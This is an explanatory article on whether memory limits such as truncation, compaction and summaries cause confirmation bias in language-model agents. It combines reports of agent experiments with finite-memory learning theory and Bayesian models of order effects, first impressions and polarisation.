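# Memory limits and confirmation bias in language-model agents on long tasks

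## What do "memory limit" and "confirmation bias" mean for a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and chooses again. Programmers use agents to find and fix software bugs, and analysts use them to gather information. A long task produces more text than the model can read at once, so the software around the model must shorten the record of earlier work or leave parts of it out.

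In psychology, confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, more than the evidence warrants. An agent that settles on an early explanation and keeps it despite contrary results appears to have this bias, and its limited memory is an obvious possible cause. The mathematics of learning with a fixed number of memory states makes this more plausible, since even the best learner of that kind ignores much evidence and relies on first impressions. Testing whether limited memory causes the bias in real agents requires more exact definitions of both terms.

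### One debugging session

In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a session of ordinary agent work. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B inside Pi, an open-source harness (the software that feeds text to the model and carries out its actions). The user complained that text copied from the screen with the mouse had stray line breaks, trailing spaces and extra indentation, and asked for a Pi extension to fix it.

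The agent read Pi's code and ran tests, and the harness added each action and result to the record. *Spine* (2026), a paper on coding agents, distinguishes this interaction history from the model context, which is the input to a single model call. The two are almost the same early in a task, but they diverge when the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can read at one time, measured in tokens (word pieces). The window in this session held 176,128 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million.

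After 333 entries the agent had found a hook, a point in Pi's copying code where an extension could step in and clean the text. It had decided in its reasoning to use the hook, but had not yet written any of the extension. By then the history had reached the harness's limit, and the harness performed compaction, replacing the older history with something shorter so that the task could continue. Harnesses usually have a model write a summary, but here a fixed rule produced a digest that contained none of the reasoning behind the decision. The agent then concluded that no hook existed, built a workaround and told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook." When the user objected, the agent found the hook again.

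Decision loss occurs when an agent's memory shrinks and a well-founded conclusion disappears. Lock-in is the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps an early hypothesis after receiving evidence that should have overturned it. Compacting memory at the wrong time makes either failure more likely. *AutoCompact* (2026), which trains agents to choose when to compact, observes that compaction triggered by length alone can happen during an unresolved stage, while the agent still needs the evidence.

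### Four kinds of memory limit

When the context window is full, the harness has to remove something. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truncation, which discards earlier interactions, from compaction. Anthropic's *Context editing* page describes a more selective option, which clears old tool results by rule and leaves the rest of the conversation in place. Truncation by age removes the oldest evidence first, so on its own it should weaken first impressions, unless the conclusion the agent drew from them remains in the window.

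Models also make poor use of distant text that is still inside the window. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that report accuracy losses of 13.9 to 85% as the context grows, even with all the relevant information present. A full-history agent, which still has its whole record in view, can therefore fail to use information in that record. This weakness also explains why harnesses compact long before they have to. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends keeping the active context small partly because response quality declines as it grows, and for some workloads it recommends compacting at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

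A rewritten summary is a different kind of limit, because someone or something has to choose what goes in it. Woolford and Suzuki describe a summary as a prediction of what the session will need. The prediction has to fit in very little space. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models histories of increasing length. The input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, while the average summary grew only about threefold, to some 3,000 tokens, or 3% of the longest input. When they had a model summarise the same history ten times, the summaries differed in length and content, and the differences were generally greater for longer histories.

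*CompAct-Bench* measures how often an agent still finishes its task after such shortening. Chen and colleagues took tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, had a model compact the history to about a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent continue. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with memory, because each continuation had to finish within the number of actions that one earlier successful run had needed. Researchers cannot always inspect what the compacted history retains, since OpenAI, for example, carries earlier state forward in an encrypted item that it does not intend people to read.

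With retrieval, the agent keeps its record in an outside store and fetches pieces of it. The store may be complete, but the agent sees only what its query returns. In the Pi session, the agent had a recall tool that could not reach its earlier reasoning, the only place it had stated its decision. An agent that does not know what is missing also has little reason to look. If it searches using terms from the hypothesis it favours, it will tend to get back records that mention that hypothesis.

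### How a sound learner changes its mind

To call an agent biased is to compare it with a learner that handles evidence correctly. The usual standard is Bayesian updating. Suppose an agent considers two explanations for a program error, a corrupted cache (stored copies of earlier results) and a faulty database query, and starts out at even odds, 1:1. It clears the cache and the error vanishes. Say this result has a probability of 0.8 if the cache is at fault and 0.2 if the query is. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, is then 0.8/0.2 = 4. Bayes' rule for two hypotheses is a multiplication:

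odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds on the cache hypothesis become 4:1, a probability of 80%. The agent then runs the program on a fresh machine with no cached data, and the error comes back. If this result has a probability of 0.1 under the cache hypothesis and 0.6 under the query hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1/6. The odds on the cache hypothesis fall to 4:6, a probability of 40%, so the agent should now lean towards the query hypothesis.

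A first check on any learner is to reverse the order of the two observations. The probability is then 1/7, about 14%, after the fresh-machine run alone, and again 40% after clearing the cache, because multiplication gives the same product in either order. In general, a sound learner's final belief does not depend on the order of exchangeable evidence, meaning observations whose joint probability under each hypothesis is the same in any order. A learner that ends above 40% when the cache result comes first, and below 40% when it comes last, shows a first-impression effect.

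In a debugging task, the order of the evidence often affects what it means. A test that fails and then passes after an edit means something different from a test that passes and then fails. Agents also choose what to look at next, so an early result can change which evidence they collect as well as how they weigh it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave search agents the same first page of results and swapped only the positions of the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer. They detected an effect in nine of ten models, where putting the misleading document first raised adoption of the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. In another task, where they supplied all the evidence in full at the outset, they detected an order effect in only one model. The two tasks differ in more than search, so the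 comparison is loose, but an order effect in a live agent need not come from how it weighs evidence.

The other check looks forward. A sound learner cannot predict the direction in which its own belief will move, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow it should be more confident today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

expected belief after the next observation = present belief

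The debugging example satisfies it. If the agent gives the cache explanation an 80% probability, it should expect the error to return on the fresh machine with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. If the error returns, the agent's belief in the cache explanation falls to 40%. If it does not, that belief rises to 90%. The average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%, which is where the agent started. The possible fall is larger than the possible rise but less likely, so the two balance.

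He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested for the martingale property in *Martingale Score*. By "belief" they mean the confidence a model expresses in its output, as rated by a second model, and the word means no more than that for agents generally. Across many questions, they fitted a straight line relating the change in belief to the belief beforehand. A slope of zero fits the martingale property. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which they call belief entrenchment. At a slope of 0.1, a belief of 80% gains six percentage points more per reasoning step, on average, than a belief of 20%. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which the model reasoned step by step.

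Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study covered their internal reasoning, not the search for new evidence. The measure is also limited because the martingale property concerns a learner's own expectations, and it shows up in real data only if the learner's starting beliefs match actual frequencies. A forecaster who gives 60% to claims that turn out true 80% of the time will drift upwards as evidence arrives, even if they handle it without bias. A positive slope is therefore a warning sign of bias, but it needs support from a second kind of evidence.

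### Confirmation bias and failures that resemble it

An agent with confirmation bias may seek only favourable evidence, misread what it finds, or read it correctly but give it too little weight. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the first of these. It adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which a player sees three numbers, guesses the hidden rule behind them, and proposes further triples to learn whether they fit. A compatible test is a triple that obeys the player's current guess, and an incompatible test is one that breaks it. The model Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, proposed about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones.

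Such a ratio suggests confirmation bias but does not prove it, because compatible tests can also refute a guess. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", the triple 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets the answer no, which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on generally broad target rules, under which compatible tests seldom refute a guess.

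Xiao and Yu planted a wrong hypothesis in the question to separate bias in the search for evidence from bias after the search. With the hypothesis planted, GPT-5.6 Luna was 55.5 percentage points less likely to find any counter-evidence in its searches. GLM-5 found counter-evidence as often as it did without it, but still lost 21.2 points of accuracy, so the error arose after the search. The final answers alone would have shown the same failure in both models.

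Anchoring means giving information more weight because it came first. The swapped search results are an example, since a result's position on the page is not evidence that it is true. Evaluators often use the word more loosely. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) includes a case in which the model kept to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds and never identified the patient's relapsed bone-marrow disease. The evaluators labelled this anchoring, but the record would look the same if the model had interpreted the later findings in a biased way. Only a rerun with the findings in a different order could distinguish the two explanations.

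Stale information can mislead even an agent that doesn't favor any hypothesis. For example, an agent might fix the fault behind a failing login test but leave the test listed as failing in its notes, then start repairing the login code again an hour later. Any other outdated note would mislead it in the same way, and running the test again would correct the mistake. To guard against this, the coding tool Claude Code adds a notice after compaction that the summary may be out of date.

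An agent can repeat an error without any belief causing it to. It may run the same fruitless search twice, which looks like stubbornness from outside, simply because the record of the first attempt is gone. In the failed *CompAct-Bench* runs, Chen and colleagues found that agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the compacted text had left out an important fact.

Reasonable persistence is easy to mistake for confirmation bias, because in both cases the agent carries on after an unwelcome result. If an agent is 95% sure of its hypothesis, the odds are 19 to 1. An observation three times more probable under the rival hypothesis lowers them to 19 to 3, or 86%, so the agent is right to continue. When Woolford and Suzuki let the Pi agent keep its whole history, it followed its early plan in all 15 runs, and the plan was sound. Counting how often agents stick to their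 first idea is therefore a poor measure of bias unless we also know what the evidence supported.

### What the causal claim requires

"Memory limits cause confirmation bias" can be true of an agent only if three things hold together.

An agent shows confirmation bias only if it favours its early hypothesis more than the evidence it received warrants. The order check, the martingale check or a direct comparison with the correct odds can test for this. A bad outcome after compaction does not establish the bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task may fail after compaction even when compaction did not cause the failure.

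The bias also has to grow when memory shrinks and nothing else changes. Woolford and Suzuki's experiment is a good model for testing this. They saved a copy of the Pi session just before its first compaction and restarted it from that point many times. The agent kept its direction in 15 of 15 runs with no compaction and in 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary. The task, files and earlier history were identical, so compaction probably caused the difference, although the uncompacted runs needed a larger context window and so used a slightly different configuration of the same model. However, this result goes against the claim, because the agent was less likely to keep an early conclusion when it had less memory. A test for lock-in needs the same design, but with an early hypothesis that is wrong and later evidence that refutes it.

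Finally, a memory limit explains the bias only if the bias is weaker when the model can see its full history. Suppose full-history agents keep a refuted hypothesis in 40 runs out of 100, and agents with a summary keep it in 43. The memory limit then accounts for at most three of the 43, and a larger window would help very little. Even a wide gap may not come from the memory limit if the model writes its own summary. A model that plays down contrary results while it can see them will probably play them down in its summary too, and the agent then works from a slanted record. Researchers can test for this by shortening the history to the same length with a fixed rule, or with a summariser that has never seen the hypothesis. If the gap then closes, the slant came from how the model handled the evidence, not from the shortage of space.

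## Why does the best learner with few memory states ignore evidence and favour first impressions?

The learner that weighed a corrupted cache against a faulty query stored its odds exactly. Each new observation can produce odds it has never stored before, so the memory it needs has no upper limit. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) derived a limit on how accurate a learner can become with a fixed number of memory states. The learner that comes closest to this limit ignores almost all evidence once it is as sure as its memory allows.

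### Two hypotheses and a stream of signals

One of two hypotheses, H or L, is true and stays true, and both are equally likely at the start. The learner receives a stream of signals, each of which is either h, favouring H, or l, favouring L. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability ρ (rho), which is above one half, and the signals are independent of one another given the true hypothesis. The examples below use ρ = 0.6, so a single signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

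The learner has N memory states. When a signal arrives, it chooses its next state based only on its current state and the signal, then forgets the signal. The choice may be partly random. The learner knows ρ and follows a fixed rule, and storing the rule does not count against its memory. The rule cannot change with time, because a learner that could track time without using memory could get round the limit with as few as three states, as Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz explain in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023).

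Hellman and Cover let the signals continue forever and measured the long-run share of wrong answers. Wilson's (2003) economics working paper, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied a task that ends at a random time. Before each signal, there is a small chance η (eta) that the stream stops and the learner must answer, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With η = 0.001, the learner can expect about 1,000 signals, but it never knows how many are left. Most of Wilson's results concern values of η close to zero, where the learner expects a long task.

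### What three states can do

A learner with two states can do no better than copy the latest signal. It is right 60% of the time, however many signals it receives, because it cannot accumulate evidence.

A third state changes this. The three states are the L state, the middle state and the H state. The learner starts in the middle, moves to the H state on an h and to the L state on an l. It answers according to its current state, and in the middle it can only guess. Another h in the H state has no effect because there is no higher state. When an l arrives in the H state, the learner goes back to the middle with probability c, which the rule must specify. The L state works the same way with the signals reversed.

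If c is 0, the learner stays forever in the state its first signal sent it to. It is right 60% of the time, so the third state does not improve its accuracy.

If c is above 0, the learner keeps moving between the states, and one can work out how it divides its time. Over a long run it must enter the H state as often as it leaves it, and the same goes for the L state. Suppose H is true, so that h arrives with probability ρ. Then

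time in middle × ρ = time in H state × (1 − ρ) × c

time in middle × (1 − ρ) = time in L state × ρ × c

Dividing the first line by the second gives

time in H state / time in L state = (ρ/(1 − ρ))²

The leaving probability c has cancelled out, so with ρ = 0.6 the learner spends 2.25 times as long in the correct extreme state as in the wrong one, whether it leaves those states readily or almost never. But c does affect how much time it spends in the middle, where its answer is no better than a guess. The table shows the result for an endless stream of signals.

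| Probability of leaving on a contrary signal | Share of time in the middle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 63.2% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 68.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 60.0% |

On an endless stream, accuracy keeps rising towards 69.2% as c shrinks, but drops to 60% when c reaches zero. This jump is why, as Hellman and Cover found, there is in general no best rule, only rules that come as close to the limit as one likes.

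A best rule does exist in Wilson's model because the stream eventually stops, so a learner that leaves its extreme states too rarely may not correct a bad start in time. For ρ = 0.6, the best leaving probability c is roughly 0.04 when about 1,000 signals are expected and roughly 0.0045 when 100,000 are expected. The task is a hundred times longer but c is only about ten times smaller. This is in line with Wilson's proof, which uses leaving probabilities proportional to the square root of η, the chance that the stream stops after each signal. A learner with a longer task ahead therefore ignores a larger share of the contrary evidence but changes its mind more often over the whole task.

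The learner can ignore an l without loss because its memory is coarse. The H state represents odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69.2%. One l should lower the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, but the learner has no state for 60%. It can stay at 69.2%, which is too high, or move to 50%, which is too low. At the best c these two options are equally good, so it loses nothing by choosing between them at random. A Bayesian would move to 50% after a second l, but this learner has kept no record of the first, so it treats every contrary signal as if it were the only one.

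A learner with a coin can wait for many contrary signals without counting them. With c = 0.05, it leaves after 20 on average. A learner without a coin cannot wait as long with the same number of states, because its only source of rare events is the signals themselves. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz base their proof that coinless learners can need many more states on this restriction, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*. Hellman and Cover (1971) had already shown, in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, that for any fixed number of states there are problems on which every coinless learner does little better than guess, while a two-state learner with a coin is almost always right. The gap looks smaller when memory is measured in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of states. Hellman (1972) proved, in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory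 Decision Schemes*, that for any given problem a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the missing coin, however large the memory already is.

Stubbornness helps only if the learner is about equally stubborn in both states. If it leaves the H state ten times as readily as the L state, it is in the L state most of the time whatever the truth is, and its accuracy falls to about 57%.

### The general formula

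With more states the rule has the same shape. The learner starts in the middle and moves up one state for each h and down one for each l. When it reaches state 1 or state N, it leaves only with a small probability when a contrary signal arrives. Wilson proves that for small η this is the best rule for three or more states. As η approaches zero, its accuracy approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N − 1))

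For ρ = 0.6 and N = 5, accuracy is 83.5%. If the learner never leaves an extreme state after reaching it, the exponent shrinks to (N − 1)/2 and accuracy falls to 69.2%, the same as for the best three-state learner. This version is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler plays until reaching a target or going broke. With five states, this learner stops learning once it has received two more signals of one kind than of the other.

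A learner that always leaves its extreme states when a contrary signal arrives loses about as much accuracy as one that never leaves them. Both mistakes waste roughly half the memory. Hellman's formula for a learner that responds to every signal has the exponent N/2 when the number of states, N, is even. With four states, such a learner is right 69.2% of the time, compared with 77.1% for one that rarely leaves its extremes. With five states, the learner that responds to every signal is right 72.5% of the time.

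Hellman and Cover's own result covers signals of any kind. Take the highest likelihood ratio that any signal can have in favour of H and divide it by the lowest, and call the result γ (gamma). For equally likely hypotheses, the smallest possible error is

1 / (γ^((N − 1)/2) + 1)

In the two-signal case γ = 1.5/(1/1.5) = 2.25, and the formula matches Wilson's. The proof that no learner can do better extends the argument about entering and leaving. Each memory state has odds, the ratio of the time the learner spends there when H is true to the time it spends there when L is true. Berg and colleagues explain that the odds of two neighbouring states can differ by a factor of at most γ, because even the most informative signals cannot separate them further. A chain of N states has N − 1 such steps, so the top state's odds are at most γ^(N − 1) times the bottom state's. A learner that is seldom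 wrong under either hypothesis needs some states with very high odds and others with very low odds, and a short chain cannot provide both.

Accuracy improves quickly with memory. At ρ = 0.6, thirteen states (less than four bits) are enough for 99% accuracy. With a small memory, though, a strong starting belief can make evidence useless. Hellman and Cover's formula for unequal starting odds holds only while those odds are no greater than γ^(N − 1), which is about 5 to 1 for three states and ρ = 0.6. If the starting odds favour H by more than that, no three-state learner can gather enough evidence to justify answering L, so the best learner answers H every time.

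### How sure the learner is in each state

The five-state learner's states correspond to beliefs in H of 16.5%, 30.8%, 50%, 69.2% and 83.5%. Wilson describes N states as a memory with N − 1 slots. In state i, the learner believes what a Bayesian would believe after i − 1 h signals and N − i l signals. A new h signal replaces a stored l signal, so the difference between the two counts changes by two.

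Each signal moves the learner's belief as far as two signals should. After two h signals, the five-state learner is in its top state and gives H a probability of 83.5%, while a Bayesian gives it 69.2%. The learner's figure is correct given only its state, because over a long task H is true in 83.5% of the cases in which the learner is in its top state, though it is too high for someone who knows that those two signals are the whole history.

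After a long history, the learner is underconfident instead of overconfident. If h has come up ten more times than l, a Bayesian is 98.3% sure, but the learner cannot go above 83.5%. Wilson proves that for small η such learners are almost always overconfident when the difference between the counts is above zero and below N − 1, and always underconfident when it is greater than N − 1. A Bayesian also eventually stops responding to evidence, but only when it is nearly certain, while the learner with few states stops at 69% or 83%.

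### Why only the most telling signals count

Real evidence varies in strength, so suppose there are four kinds of signal. A strong h appears 9% of the time if H is true and 1% if L is true, a likelihood ratio of 9. A weak h appears 54% and 36% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. The strong and weak l signals have the same probabilities with H and L swapped. Nine in ten signals are weak.

A three-state learner that moves on every signal, and rarely leaves its extreme states, reaches 74.4% accuracy. If it ignores all weak signals, it reaches 98.8%, because an extreme state can be only as informative as the signals that lead to it. If a weak h is enough to enter the H state, being in that state is weak evidence. The state becomes very reliable when the learner can enter it only on a strong h and leave it only on a strong l.

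Wilson proves this for any finite set of signals. When η is small enough, the best learner in any intermediate state acts only on the signal that most favours H and the one that most favours L. Hellman and Cover's near-optimal rules work the same way. Learning this way is slow, since the learner in the example waits ten signals on average for one it can use. A learner that might have to answer after the next signal should use whatever it gets, so the result depends on the task being long.

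When the strongest signals on the two sides are unequal, the learner's accuracy depends on the geometric mean of their strengths. If the strongest signal for H favours H by a likelihood ratio of 9 and the strongest signal for L favours L by a ratio of 4, the learner does as well as if both ratios were 6. It does this by leaving the state that rests on weaker evidence somewhat more readily. The learner is right to hold a firm belief while in that state, because it would probably have left by now if strong contrary evidence had come in, but an outsider who sees a firm belief based on weak signals will think it overconfident.

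The learner ignores weak signals on both sides, so this doesn't favour either hypothesis, but it does make an early conclusion harder to reverse. Ten weak l signals in a row should lower the odds on H by a factor of 58, far more than a single strong l does, yet they don't change this learner's memory state. Wilson notes that one very bad piece of news will therefore move the learner more than a series of moderately bad ones.

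### First impressions in short runs, last impressions in long ones

When the three-state learner with two kinds of signal and c = 0.05 receives the sequence h,l,l,l, the h moves it to the H state. Each l then has a 5% chance of moving it out of that state, so after all three it is still there with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. A Bayesian who received the same signals would give H a probability of 31%.

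If the h comes last instead, the learner is in the L state after l,l,l, and the h has a 5% chance of moving it back to the middle. Its average belief in H at the end is 32%, compared with 65% when the h comes first, which is a clear first-impression effect.

The first signal's influence fades as the run grows longer. In a run of eleven signals, an h raises the average final belief by 14.9 percentage points if it comes first and by 0.9 points if it comes last, when the other ten signals are each equally likely to be h or l. Each further signal reduces the first one's influence by 2.5%, because it might dislodge the learner. The last signal's influence is the same in runs of any length. The two are equal at about 120 signals, and in longer runs the last signal matters more.

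Wilson proves a general version that compares a block of h signals at the start of a run with an equal block at the end. For any given run length of at least (N + 1)/2 signals, the early block has the larger effect on the expected final belief if η is small enough. For any given small η, the late block has the larger effect if the run is long enough.

A leaving probability of 0.05 is close to the best for a task of about 1,000 signals, so first impressions dominate for only about the first eighth of the task the learner was built for. An experimenter who stops the learner after ten signals sees it favour first impressions most strongly, while one who waits until the end of a typical task sees it favour recent evidence. Because the theory predicts both effects, it is hard to refute unless one knows how long the learner expects the task to be. A preference for first impressions supports the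 theory only if the run was short compared with that expected length.

### How the same evidence drives two learners apart

Two learners, each with four memory states, receive the signals l, h, h. One starts in state 2 and leans towards L, with a 40% belief in H. The other starts in state 3 and leans towards H, with a 60% belief in H. The l signal moves the first learner down to state 1, an extreme state, where its belief in H is 22.9%. There it has a probability of about 90% of ignoring both h signals (again with c = 0.05). The other learner moves down to state 2, then up through state 3 to state 4, where its belief in H is 77.1%.

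The sequence contains one more h than l, so both learners should have moved towards H. Bayesians starting at 40% and 60% would have ended at 50% and 69.2%. Instead, one learner moved away from H and the other moved too far towards it. Wilson proves that for any two different, non-extreme starting states, some sequences push the learners apart like this, and that such sequences become more likely the closer either learner starts to its extreme.

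Evenly balanced evidence can also drive people further apart. Wilson considers two people who each have five memory states, one starting in state 2 and the other in state 4. Both read the same four reports, two in favour of each side. When η is close to zero, two of the six possible orders (l,h,h,l and h,l,l,h) almost always drive them to opposite extremes. Each of the other four drives one person to an extreme and leaves the other where they started, so no order brings them closer together.

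Wilson compares the model with an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly everyone came away more convinced of their original view. The model reproduces that outcome, but probably for a different reason. In the model, both people classify each report correctly and agree on how reliable it is, whereas Lord and colleagues concluded that their participants interpreted the studies to suit their existing beliefs, even treating flaws in the opposing studies as support. The participants had also just read the material, so a severe shortage of memory is a less plausible explanation. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that Wilson's mechanism explains why people polarise.

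### A bias without a reasoning error

The learner's behaviour is not a mistake, given the memory it has. Wilson proves that a learner following the best rule has nothing to gain by breaking it at any single step, if it knows only its current state and the latest signal. This result depends on the task having a constant chance of stopping. In a task of known length, the learner might be able to infer how much of the task remained, and could then sometimes do better by departing from its rule.

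Correcting the bias would make the learner less accurate. If the three-state learner with c = 0.05 responded to every contrary signal, its accuracy would fall from 68.8% to 63.2%. Keeping only the most recent evidence, as truncation by age does to an agent's history, also reduces accuracy. A window of the latest three signals takes up eight memory states, since three two-way signals have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. A learner that answers with the majority of the three gives them equal weight and has no lasting first impressions, but it is right only 64.8% of the time. The best eight-state learner, which is highly sensitive to order in short runs, is right 94.5% of the time.

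The best learner would still fail the order check described earlier, because its final belief depends on the order of exchangeable signals. So a learner that fails the check departs from Bayesian updating, but it may still be doing as well as it can with the memory it has.

Wilson's learner would, unexpectedly, have a slightly negative slope in He and colleagues' martingale test. In the H state, it cannot become any surer. It either stays at 69.2% or drops to 50%, and with c = 0.05 its belief falls by about 0.4 percentage points per signal on average over a long run. The L state mirrors this, so beliefs drift slightly towards the middle. The slopes that He and colleagues measured in language models were nearly all positive. Belief entrenchment therefore needs a different explanation, because Wilson's learner holds on to its belief without strengthening it.

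The model also covers only part of what psychologists mean by confirmation bias. Its learner is biased only in how much weight it gives to evidence. It does not choose which signals to receive and never misreads one.

### What changed between 2003 and 2014

Wilson published a revised version in *Econometrica* in 2014, also titled *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*. It treats the learner as a team of players in a game. In each period, a new player controls each memory state, knows only that state and the incoming signal, and chooses which state to pass on. All the players want the final answer to be right. The best rule is an equilibrium of this game, a result that builds on the 2003 finding that the learner never gains from a single departure from the rule. The model still explains confirmation bias and polarisation, among other behaviours.

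The 2014 version is more general because the two hypotheses no longer have to start out equally likely, and the two correct answers can have different values. In the 2003 paper's two-signal case, a learner in an intermediate state always moves when a signal arrives. For more general signals, the paper showed only that the learner moves with some positive probability after the two strongest ones. Wilson (2014), in *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"*, works out when the learner sometimes stays put after one of these signals. If the signals are unequal, the learner can have a block of intermediate states in which it always follows the strongest signal in one direction but only sometimes follows the strongest signal in the other. It can then start resisting evidence before it is as sure as its memory allows.

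The supplement also contains a case in which the best learner never leaves an extreme state. It needs only two of its three states, answering L until the first h arrives and H from then on. This requires an h that is much stronger evidence than an l, starting odds and payoffs that slightly favour answering L, and a real chance that the decision will come soon. These conditions cannot hold when η is close to zero, so permanent lock-in is not optimal on a long task in this model, even for a learner with very little memory.

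## Can limited memory produce the same bias in other ways?

Wilson's learner is biased only because it has too few memory states to record small changes in belief. Besides weighing the signals it is given, an agent hunting for a bug must interpret unclear results, decide whether to rerun a test and choose where to look next. Other models show how forgetting can bias each of these steps. None of the models describes a language-model agent, so any resemblance to one is only an analogy until experiments on agents support it.

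### Storing the reading instead of the evidence

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, describe a learner deciding between two hypotheses, A and B. A clear signal is either a, which favours A, or b, which favours B, and it points to the true hypothesis with probability p. Other signals are ambiguous, written ab. These are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so a Bayesian who remembered them as ambiguous would ignore them. This learner instead reads each one as a or b, whichever fits its current belief. It stores only that reading and later counts it as a clear signal.

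Suppose hypothesis A is that a corrupted cache causes an error, and hypothesis B is that a faulty query causes it. Let p be 2/3, so a clear signal has a likelihood ratio of 2. The learner starts at even odds and receives one clear signal for A, then three ambiguous reports.

| Signal | Stored as | Belief in A from stored readings | Belief in A from raw signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 66.7% | 66.7% |
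| ab | a | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| ab | a | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| ab | a | 94.1% | 66.7% |

The whole rise from 67% to 94% comes from the learner's own interpretations of the signals. A learner that had stored the raw signals would return to even odds after a single clear b, but this one needs four.

The learner also fails the order check. If a clear b follows the four signals in the table, the learner ends up 89% confident in A. If the clear b comes first and the clear a last, it ends up 11% confident. A Bayesian ends up at 50% in both orders.

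Fryer and colleagues give an example with two learners, one starting with a 75% belief in A and the other with 25%. Both receive the same eight signals: three a, one b, three ambiguous and one empty. The first learner's belief in A rises to 99%, and the second's falls to 14%. If they had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have ended at 92% and 57%. The second learner moved away from A even though three of its four clear signals supported A.

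More evidence may never correct the error. Suppose p = 2/3, A is false, half of the signals are ambiguous, and the learner leans towards A. It stores an a for every ambiguous signal and for the third of clear signals that are misleading. Two thirds of its new entries then favour A, the same share it would expect if A were true, so the learner cannot detect the mistake from its record. It can become permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis once the share of ambiguous signals exceeds (p − 1/2)/p, which is a quarter when p = 2/3. Wilson's learner, by contrast, always eventually leaves its extreme states on a long task.

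In most respects this learner has a far better memory than Wilson's. It can store any number of readings and hold any degree of belief, and it forgets only which entries were guesses. Extra space would help only if the learner used it to mark the guesses. The learner could also avoid the error without extra space, by acting on its guess and leaving its belief unchanged. The double counting therefore comes from the model's assumption that the learner has to remember its guesses as evidence, not from a shortage of memory.

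Guessing can be sensible. In the model, each ambiguous signal has a true value, a or b, and the learner scores a point for naming it. Guessing from its current belief gives the learner the best chance of being right at that moment. Fryer and colleagues prove that this rule is close to optimal for a learner that cares mainly about its next few points or is nearly certain at the start.

The rule is a mistake for a patient learner. It should first interpret ambiguous signals at random, so that its false entries tend to cancel out, and interpret them according to its belief only after a long enough trial period. If it is patient enough, it then scores almost as well as a learner that knew the true hypothesis from the start.

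The same thing happens when the evidence is a series of measurements. Suppose a learner estimates that a request takes 100 milliseconds, then measures 200, and the two figures are equally reliable. A Bayesian would move to 150. This learner first reads the measurement as 150, because of what it already believes, and then averages that reading with its old estimate to get 125. Over a long series of such measurements, the starting estimate keeps half of the weight, the first measurement a sixth, and the second a twelfth. For a Bayesian, all three weights would shrink towards zero.

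Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 608 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. People with the most opposed prior beliefs differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summaries. On at least one of the two topics, more than half of the participants ended further from the average belief than they started. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model of this kind. These results support the idea that people interpret unclear evidence to fit their beliefs. But Fryer and colleagues did not vary how much participants could remember, so their experiment cannot show that forgetting was responsible.

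Of all these models, this one most closely resembles what happens in an agent that writes summaries. An agent that favours the cache hypothesis might summarise an inconclusive log as "log consistent with cache fault". Compaction then removes the log, and at the next step the agent treats the phrase as an established fact. Its memory no longer records the statement's provenance, meaning where it came from, and in particular whether the environment reported it or the agent inferred it. How often agents' summaries lose provenance needs to be measured.

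### The same bias with nothing forgotten

Twenty years earlier, Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, described a learner that has perfect memory but misreads evidence. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis it currently favours, the learner mistakes it for a supporting signal with probability q. The learner is unaware of these mistakes and would do better without them, but it otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Rabin and Schrag base q on psychological experiments rather than deriving it from a limit on memory.

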